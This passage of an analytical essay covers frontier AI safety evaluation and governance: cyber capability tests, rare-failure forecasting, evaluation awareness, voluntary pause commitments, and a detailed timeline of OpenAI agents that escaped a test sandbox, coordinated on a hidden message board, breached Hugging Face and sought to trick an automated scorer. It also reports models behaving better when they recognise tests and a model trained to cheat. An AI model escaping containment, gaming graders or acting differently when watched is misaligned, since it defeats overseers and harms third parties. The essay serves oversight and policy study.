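This evidence is much closer to real harm than a biology quiz, since a working attack on a real browser is already dangerous, but it doesn't match the threshold exactly. One way to reach the Critical level is to attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI described results on only a few targets, and its September summary made the slightly weaker claim that nobody had to guide "each step". OpenAI therefore relied on judgment as well as measurement when it generalized from a few difficult targets to many others. That generalization is reasonable, because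 a model that can break a heavily defended browser can probably break less protected software.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack systems without permission. It gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted decoys that they could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI designed this test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Testers find it much easier to measure a kind of misbehaviour once they have seen it happen, so a new model can pass every existing test and still misbehave in a way nobody has thought to test for.

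### Rare failures in millions of conversations

When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol refused 59%. Even with Astra, someone who tried 20 requests chosen at random from the same set would have an 83% chance of getting at least one past the model, although OpenAI's other safeguards might then block the answer.

Testing could miss a very rare failure. If each request has a one-in-a-million chance of producing dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 requests will find none 99.9% of the time, but a million requests from real users will produce them at least once 63% of the time.

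In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to estimate the risk of rare harmful answers from a small test. A model that refuses a request once might answer if someone sent the same request again. They therefore measured each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that it would produce the harmful answer, even when the model usually refused.

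Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and these follow a pattern that statisticians know from studying extreme events. Let *p*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one request in *n* exceeds. Then, for large *n*,

−ln *p*(*n*) = *C* / *n*ᵏ

The constants *C* and *k* come from the ten riskiest requests in the small test. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 works once in 10,000 attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 works once in 1,000 attempts. The left-hand side of the equation then falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest request in 10,000 should therefore work about once in 180 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 49.

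Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 requests to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer. A tenfold error is large, but a developer that tested the 900 requests in the ordinary way might have seen no harmful answers. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they falsely reassure developers. Across all tests of this kind in the study, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

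The method predicts what will happen when more people use the same model, but it does not predict what the next model will do. Its two constants describe how one model responds to one source of requests. Training a new model changes its answers, so the developer can find the new constants only by testing it. Jones and colleagues also assumed that real requests would resemble those in the test and that attackers would not learn from their failures. Real attackers do learn, and they can copy tricks that worked for others.

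Later work has the same limit. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 harmful requests, each worded in 25 different ways, and predicted the risk from 70% of these 7,725 prompts using the other 30%. The predictions were reliable, but the split was random, so both parts probably contained different wordings of the same requests.

### Anthropic's argument from earlier models

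Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers the company's models up to July 15, including a stronger one, Model 2, that it does not plan to release. Part of the report's argument rests on experience with earlier models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), goes through the report's reasoning about misalignment claim by claim.

Anthropic starts by arguing that its models probably can't do much in secret, because they are bad at complicated reasoning that they don't write down and at disguising what they do. It then divides misalignment into problems it knows about, unknown problems that would show up in many situations, and unknown problems that would appear only in special circumstances. For each group,

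risk = chance that the problem exists × harm it would cause × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic expects little catastrophic harm from the problems it knows about. It considers an unknown but widespread problem very unlikely, since training or testing should have exposed it. It is less confident about problems that appear only in special circumstances, and Mowshowitz finds that its argument about these rests mostly on its experience so far. That experience would do little to reveal a model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it.

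Anthropic accepts that much of the argument would fail if its models were better at acting in secret than it thinks. It also worries that their abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz shares that worry and suggests how it could happen. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught will not try to deceive its developer until it has a good chance of succeeding. Several generations could then behave well only because they were too weak to get away with deception, and their good behaviour would not be evidence of how a stronger model would behave. There may still be some warning, because a less capable model might misjudge its chances and get caught. Developers would then have to treat the failed attempt as a warning rather than an isolated mistake.

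The passages on future risks in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview refer only to risks from failures similar to those Anthropic found in that model, not to everything that might go wrong with later models. Anthropic added this clarification three days after publishing the report.

Test findings may not carry over even between versions of a single model in development. Anthropic now reviews a model before its staff start using it, but most or all of the evidence comes from earlier saved versions of that model. Different tests can also show different amounts of improvement from one model to the next. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's combined capability index, a gap that Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of diagnosing past problems from Anthropic's own research, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.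 A company that looked only at the combined index might have assumed that its findings about Mythos 5 still largely applied to Model 2.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the August report raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. In its later assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the "low" rating and said that it reflected greater uncertainty after those incidents. Anthropic had learned from them that its tests had left it too confident. Mowshowitz also found the old rating inconsistent, because the total risk could hardly have been "very low" when Anthropic rates the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model as "low".

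### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a problem for almost any test of how a model behaves. If a test would catch a dangerous model with probability *s* when the model didn't recognize it, and such a model recognizes a fraction *a* of tests and behaves well in all of them, then

chance of catching the model = *s* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose a test has a 90% chance of catching a dangerous model that doesn't recognize it as a test. If the model recognizes 29% of tests and hides the danger in those, the chance of catching it falls to 64%. If it recognizes 90%, the chance falls to 9%. Nobody can measure a dangerous model's recognition rate by testing a harmless one, and a dangerous model has more reason to look for signs of a test.

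The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's own tests. It did so more often when the test concerned resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, so the average understates the problem in the tests that matter most. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized", so developers who search only the model's written reasoning will miss some of it.

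An experiment in the August report shows how a model's awareness of being tested can change the result. Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means, including cheating. When researchers presented a coding exercise as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and it often reasoned that the test rewarded not cheating. Presenting the exercise this way made no significant difference to the model before that training, when it had not yet learned to adjust its behaviour to whatever the grader wanted.

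Outside evidence also suggests that evaluation awareness is a serious problem. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. Anthropic said in August that awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that it could undermine them a lot, and far more if the model is dangerous. The formula above supports him, although it assumes the worst case for how a dangerous model would behave.

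Bad behaviour in a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour, but it can mislead too. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues ran simulations in which leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts. A model might behave this way partly because it treats the scenario as fiction.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take a real setting for a simulation. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic about three incidents that the company found when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. Its models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises, and at least one had made this mistake. Making tests more realistic could reduce evaluation awareness, but a model that has learned to doubt whether anything is real may be more reckless outside a test. Developers therefore also need evidence from ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test,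 and from the model's internals, where they may detect awareness that it doesn't express.

### Who has to prove what

Tests often leave it uncertain whether a model is dangerous, so it matters whether a company adds safeguards only after someone has shown danger or whenever it cannot rule danger out. OpenAI took the second, more cautious approach with Astra in August, and Anthropic did so when it became unclear whether its models' biology capabilities were dangerous.

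The better choice depends on the cost of the response. If a model is dangerous with probability *p*, the safeguards would prevent harm *L* if it is, and they cost *C*, they are worth adding when

*p* > *C* / *L*

If the safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent $500 billion of harm, a company should add them whenever the probability of that harm is above 0.2%. None of the tests described here could show that the probability is that low. It therefore makes sense to add fairly cheap safeguards against catastrophic harm unless the danger can be ruled out. Society loses much more when a company withholds a model that could help doctors or find software flaws, so withholding one requires stronger evidence.

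False alarms can waste resources and delay useful work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what it monitors, and the stricter controls on its research also caused expensive delays. It warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work. While defenders wait for a tool like Astra, the flaws it could find remain unfixed. Anthropic found the burden of its ASL-3 safeguards reasonable but doubts that it will be at higher levels.

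Requiring proof of safety also becomes less useful for telling models apart as they improve. Once every leading model passes the easy tests, companies can't rule out danger for any of them, so the rule applies to all new models. That is acceptable if the result is better filters, but if the result is a halt, companies will have a strong reason to weaken the rule or redefine the threshold. A company that acts on suspicion may also put itself at a disadvantage while its competitors wait for proof.

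Waiting for proof is riskiest in biology, where nobody can run the experiment that would settle the question and the first conclusive evidence might be an attack. In cybersecurity, researchers can demonstrate the danger on an isolated computer, which makes a short wait more tolerable as long as the isolation holds. The breach at Hugging Face happened during a test, so the tests themselves need strong safeguards.

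The burden of proof also affects who looks for evidence. If officials must prove that a model is dangerous, its developer has little reason to pay for a trial that might help them do so. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe enough gives it a reason to fund good studies, but also a reason to choose tests that are easy to pass. Independent evaluators would then need to help decide which tests count.

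OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a workable compromise of adding safeguards on suspicion and collecting better evidence before deciding on release. OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm classification in 25 days. Questions about biological risk can't be settled that quickly, so precautions adopted on suspicion may have to stay in place for several generations of models.

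## Do voluntary commitments hold when they become costly?

A safety commitment is easy to keep until it starts to hurt a company's business. Keeping safeguards in place for several generations of models is expensive, especially for a company whose rivals do without them. Customers may prefer a competing model that refuses fewer requests, and a company that delays a release may lose its lead.

### The competition problem

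In a hypothetical example, two companies, Alpha and Beta, each have a powerful new model with unfinished safeguards. Each can delay until the safeguards are ready or proceed without them. Each possible outcome has a score for each company, which combines everything the company cares about, including profit, influence and the risk of disaster.

| | Beta delays | Beta proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
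| Alpha delays | Alpha 0, Beta 0 | Alpha −5, Beta 1 |
| Alpha proceeds | Alpha 1, Beta −5 | Alpha −4, Beta −4 |

If Beta delays, Alpha gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by delaying. If Beta proceeds, Alpha gets −4 by proceeding and −5 by delaying. Alpha therefore does one point better by proceeding whatever Beta does, and Beta is in the same position. So both proceed and get −4, although both would prefer the 0 they'd get if both delayed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to delay doesn't solve it, because each company still gains by breaking the promise.

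Repeated dealings can solve it. Companies release new models every few months, so Alpha could delay for as long as Beta does, and never delay again if Beta cheats. By cheating, Beta would gain one point now and lose four in every later round. If δ is the weight a company gives to each round compared with the one before, keeping the deal is worthwhile when

1 ≤ 4δ + 4δ² + 4δ³ + … = 4δ / (1 − δ)

This is true whenever δ is at least 0.2, so even quite impatient companies could cooperate. But the calculation assumes that Alpha notices the cheating after one round. If Beta could cheat unnoticed for four rounds, δ would have to be at least 0.67. The threat also fails if a company expects no later rounds, for instance because it believes the first company to achieve recursive self-improvement will stay ahead permanently.

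Reputation could change the scores themselves. If a company lost more than one point in recruits and customers by proceeding without safeguards, delaying would be the better choice whatever its rival did. Amodei's "Race to the Top" depends on this pressure. He thinks the approach works best when the most responsible company is also the leading one, but admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He also suspects that some job candidates praise whatever practice they think will get them hired, which could mislead other companies about what recruits want.

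A bad reputation also harms a company less when its competitors have one too. If the reputational penalty disappears whenever both companies proceed, Alpha will delay only if it expects Beta to delay too.

An outside regulator can help by fining violations, though the fine has to be larger if companies often escape detection. If the regulator caught a quarter of violations, the fine would have to exceed four points to outweigh the one-point gain from cheating. An outside evaluator that can't fine anyone can still help by revealing cheating sooner, which makes a deal between the companies easier to sustain.

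The outcome depends heavily on the one point a company gains by proceeding while the other delays. If Alpha believed that releasing an unsafe model would damage Alpha itself, that score might be −1. Alpha would then prefer to delay if it trusted Beta to do the same, so reliable information about Beta might be enough to persuade it. Companies that take their own warnings seriously should be closer to this case, but competition can still push them to proceed if they don't trust each other.

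### Clauses about rivals

A company that promises to delay regardless of what its rivals do risks the worst score, −5. Escape clauses reduce that risk by letting the company relax its safeguards if competitors don't match them. OpenAI's framework has such a clause, and Anthropic dropped its broader commitment to pause partly because competitors might not pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors.

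These clauses can be defended as a version of Alpha's strategy. If a careful company promises to delay for as long as its rival does, the rival has a reason to delay, and the company doesn't have to accept unlimited losses. But the strategy works only if the company can see what its rival is doing and doesn't use weak evidence as an excuse to proceed.

Companies justify relaxing their safeguards by pointing to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose that releasing one company's model would raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 3%. A similar model from a second company might then raise it only to 3.5%, because most of the people who would misuse the second model can already misuse the first. The second company can truthfully say its model adds half a percentage point.

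This reasoning becomes circular if neither model is out yet and each company expects the other to release. Each takes responsibility for half a point of risk, or one point between them, while the total risk rises by 2.5 points. Each company uses the other's expected release to justify its own, even though both might have refused to release first.

It therefore matters whether a clause depends on what a rival has done or might do. OpenAI's clause applies only after a competitor has released a similarly dangerous system. Anthropic's promise to delay models past its automated research threshold is easier to escape, because it applies only if the company has strong evidence about competitors' models and safeguards. American companies are often only a few months apart and keep their best models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have such evidence.

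The companies' calls for a general pause had similar conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind expressed support for the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on identical, verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and the proposals didn't specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

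Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at an OpenAI staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic have so far announced their pauses separately.

### What companies have promised in writing

A company can keep a vague commitment under almost any commercial pressure, because almost anything it does will be compatible with that commitment. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organization that studies AI risk management, measured how much the frameworks commit companies to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

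Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score using the best existing practices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
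| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Low scores for analysis are easier to excuse than low scores for governance, because nobody yet knows how to measure many of the risks. A company can appoint an executive in charge of risk or give its internal auditors a role without any new science. Yet the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

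Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already identified. None reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do instead of protections they would put in place. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured their risks relative to competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry.

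Companies' safety frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most expensive actions, including pausing development. This wording lets companies respond to new evidence, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has broken its word. California's SB 53 could make this worse because it fines companies for breaking their published frameworks, which gives lawyers a reason to prefer promises that are hard to violate.

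For the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators that go beyond their frameworks to include testing, current harms, whistleblower protection and plans for avoiding existential catastrophe. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with Cs and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Anthropic also had the highest grade for frameworks alone, a B−. The companies did worst on plans for existential safety, where none scored above a D+.

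The reviewers called the retreat from pause commitments a "moving goalpost". The index recommends that Anthropic restore its commitment and that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it is not neutral on these questions, although the independent experts assign the grades.

Both studies mainly grade documents and disclosures. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does, and that their scores measure whether commitments exist more than how good they are. The index also uses test results, company surveys and the record of past incidents, but a company that discloses little tends to score badly even if it is careful in private. A company with an excellent framework could score well until it broke its promises. The index stopped collecting evidence on June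 3, 2026, before the events that put several of those promises under pressure.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's handling of Astra in August is the clearest case of a company following a rule it had already published, to its own disadvantage. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's development to put in place the safeguards its framework required, even though it had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level.

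A broader pause followed on August 18. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards and rewrote its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios described a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI attributed the added urgency to the Hugging Face breach, the early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its own research.

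OpenAI's pause in September was wider. After an agent reached the public internet during training on September 20, OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the two conditions for resuming. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and do more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses.

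OpenAI had assumed in its safety case for the run that the model could not reach the live internet. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Because OpenAI had written the assumption down, it could tell that its argument had failed and that it needed to reconsider whether to continue. But OpenAI itself decided when it had met the conditions for resuming.

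While the pause was still in force, OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for the future. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documents. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI developers can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

The pause ended on October 1, after eleven days. By November, OpenAI was running frontier training without live internet access and could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It had also begun requiring a review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before release. The pause led to lasting changes, though OpenAI designed them and judged whether they were sufficient.

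OpenAI also delayed a product during the September pause, holding back GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI also had a political reason to look careful, because the announcement came a day before AI executives were due at the White House.

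### Anthropic's activation and delays

In November, Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Financial Times reported this the day before the company's shares began trading, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic had earlier told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for greatly accelerated AI development, and by November 10 it had changed this to "has met".

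Making the announcement just before selling shares may suggest that Anthropic wasn't trying to hide bad news, but the company also had a legal reason to make it, since American securities law penalizes companies that mislead investors in a share offering. Some investors may also have considered it good news. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI is its competitive advantage.

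The activation didn't by itself require Anthropic to stop anything, because crossing the research threshold now requires a delay only when there is strong enough evidence about competitors.

Anthropic announced its delays separately, in Amodei's essay of November 30. Press reports differ on what the company delayed. Johnson treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but in the essay that figure applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The pause on releases has a condition for ending and no fixed length. Amodei lists four separate steps:

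| What Anthropic delayed | Reason | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General release of new frontier models | To improve the classifiers that detect misuse | Until the classifiers are good enough |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Not stated |
| Pretraining of its next model | To secure the weights and improve alignment | At least six weeks |
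| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later ones | To try out a speed limit on self-improvement | 14 days after training |

Anthropic may extend the six-week delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also announced the delay less than two weeks after going public, so it risked disappointing its new shareholders.

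### Promises kept and choices made

OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August followed directly from its framework. The companies' published policies had not clearly required most of the other delays. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it still delayed its models in November. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes accept delays for safety, but weaker evidence that its promises would force it to do so if its leaders wanted to continue.

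Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that it doesn't always, and that outside pressure sometimes leaves it little choice. Outsiders can't easily tell these cases apart, because companies rarely announce that they considered a pause and rejected it. They also may not disclose incidents that would justify a pause. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. Counting only announced pauses can therefore make companies look more cautious than they are.

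It is also hard to measure how much a pause hurts a company. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. If OpenAI could use the chips freed by a training pause to serve customers, the pause hurt it less than the lost training time suggests. The pause still delayed OpenAI's best models while Google DeepMind was releasing new ones.

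Both companies delayed while a rival continued, which suggests that they don't always face the choice in the invented example. The risk to their own business may have outweighed the advantage of going ahead, especially after a summer of public breaches. OpenAI tied its August pause partly to the Hugging Face breach and its September pause to another incident. Lotz reports Amodei as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's delay to pretraining. But Anthropic made its decision after its own models had attacked real systems during tests. A company may be less willing to delay when the public is paying less attention or when a danger has appeared only in its private test results, which are the circumstances in which frontier safety frameworks are supposed to work.

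None of these cases has yet involved a long delay. OpenAI's September pause lasted eleven days, and Anthropic's delay to pretraining is due to last at least six weeks. By comparison, Anthropic took seven months to activate its ASL-3 safeguards after describing its plans for them. A company that can wait six weeks without losing its lead might be unwilling to wait seven months if competitors would overtake it in that time.

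Amodei's proposals give some idea of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone. The waiting period he wants the law to impose on every frontier company is at least four times the 14 days Anthropic has so far adopted on its own.

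## How quickly have companies and governments responded?

A company willing to delay a model still has to notice a danger in time. Someone must detect the problem, disclose it and apply a temporary fix. Companies or legislators may then need to change the rules, and someone has to enforce them. An institution that is quick at one of these stages can be very slow at the next.

### The Hugging Face breach

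In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had switched off some safeguards to see everything the models could do, and ran them as agents in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and one another. The agents found flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and used it to get online and leave each other messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

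The table counts the days from July 11, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems.

| Stage | Response | Date | Days since July 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Hugging Face reports an attack by AI agents | July 16 | 5 |
| Detection | OpenAI's monitoring flags suspicious activity | July 19 | 8 |
| Temporary fix | OpenAI blocks the test and disables the message board | July 20 | 9 |
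| Disclosure | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | July 21 | 10 |
| Temporary fix | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved | July 25 | 14 |
| Changed rules | OpenAI announces that it is rewriting its framework | August 18 | 38 |
| Investigation | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | August 26 | 46 |
| Changed rules | Six companies sign the White House accord | September 29 | 80 |
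| Enforcement | California sues OpenAI | November 16 | 128 |
| Changed rules | The accord's deadline for hiring auditors | December 31 | 173 |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had already detected and responded to the intrusion, partly with its own AI. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

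Counting from July 11 also makes OpenAI look faster than it was. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to the message board but let the test continue. On July 5, after the agents crashed the package service, responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service within a day or so and resumed testing on July 7, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

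The July repair was quick but fixed only part of the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling it did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May. OpenAI needed someone to connect the alarms it already had, and more alarms would have helped little. About eight weeks passed between the first observation and the shutdown.

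Even after the decisive alarm, people took about five and a half hours to act. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, the alarm came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and the first move to stop the tests came at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and took administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI's newer emergency stop would have helped only after somebody gave the order to stop.

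OpenAI went public just one day after linking its agents to the attack, but its first explanation was partly wrong. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken in to obtain the answers to their test. METR found that the agents could already produce the answers and had broken in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. A rule written in July to keep test answers off the internet would not have addressed the main reason for the break-in.

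METR's staff arrived on July 29, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, and published their report four weeks later. That is very quick for an outside investigation. However, OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own investigation of the breach and its plans to prevent another, so the dates of its internal response come almost entirely from OpenAI itself.

### How long other incidents went unreported

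OpenAI made its announcement only five days after Hugging Face made the attack public. Companies usually took much longer when no victim had publicly disclosed the attack first.

Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Google disclosed this in September, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.

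Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked three organizations, and it had disclosed a fourth case by September 9. Meta reported a similar hack about a week after Anthropic's first announcement, but the ABC timeline doesn't date the hack, so it is unclear how long Meta took to report it. The security firm Irregular had run the tests for both Google and Meta, and its spokesperson linked Meta's case to the problem Anthropic had already disclosed. Even so, Google's case didn't become public until about a month after Meta's. A shared channel for reporting incidents might have prompted all three companies to search their records at once.

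One of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government website for health statistics on June 18. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made this public in September, after a call with Altman, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The company had also kept quiet for weeks about its agents' takeover of a German wiki page, according to *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026). On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new internal process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). By September 25, it had notified dozens of outside organizations that its agents might have affected them, and it was still reviewing past activity (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026).

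Part of the delay may have come from how OpenAI classified these events. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue and only later as misalignment. An agent that fills a stranger's website with messages may not break any security control, so a security team has little reason to report it. California's 15-day reporting deadline leaves a similar gap because it covers only critical safety incidents, a category that mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

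### What officials did after the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example (*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*). The bill has not become law. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked the company to preserve documents, Axios reported. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and sent Altman 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

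The White House accord came eleven weeks after the breach. The administration could move that quickly because the agreement was voluntary and didn't need to pass a legislature. Even so, the companies' first deadlines fall three months after the signing.

The European Commission started later but can impose real penalties. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

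The Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement. It therefore took at most about ten weeks to ask its questions and will have taken at least four months to open a formal case. That is slow compared with OpenAI's repairs, but reasonable for an agency with new powers. Those powers may not cover the breach, because the Act has an exemption for research and because the breach happened three weeks before the Commission could enforce the rules.

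So far, officials have enforced only laws that existed before the breach. California's lawsuit relies on the old law of public nuisance, and the Commission's questions rely on an act that entered into force in 2024. This is good evidence for standing powers, because officials need weeks or months to use authority they already have but may wait years for new authority.

These response times probably make everyone involved look faster than they would normally be, because the breach gave them a reason to hurry. Companies had been warning about dangerous hacking abilities since 2023, and those warnings had not led to an accord, a multistate inquiry or a pause at OpenAI. How quickly an institution reacts to an embarrassing accident is a poor guide to how quickly it would act on a forecast.

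### How long rules take to come into force

Legislatures usually take much longer than companies to change a written rule, though the gap depends on where the count starts.

| Measure | Starting point | In force | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Original bill, April 2021 | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 | 4 years 3 months; 5 years 3 months to enforcement |
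| EU Code of Practice | Drafting begins, September 2024 | Published July 10, 2025 | 9 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 1, 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 1, 2027 | 22 months |
| EU amendment postponing duties for high-risk AI | Proposal, November 2025 | July 27, 2026 | 8 months |
| OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework | First version, December 2023 | April 2025 | 16 months |
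| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Karnofsky begins pushing for changes, about early 2025 | February 24, 2026 | About a year |
| Anthropic's policy, versions 3.1 to 3.4 | Previous version | April to July 2026 | 4 to 6 weeks each |

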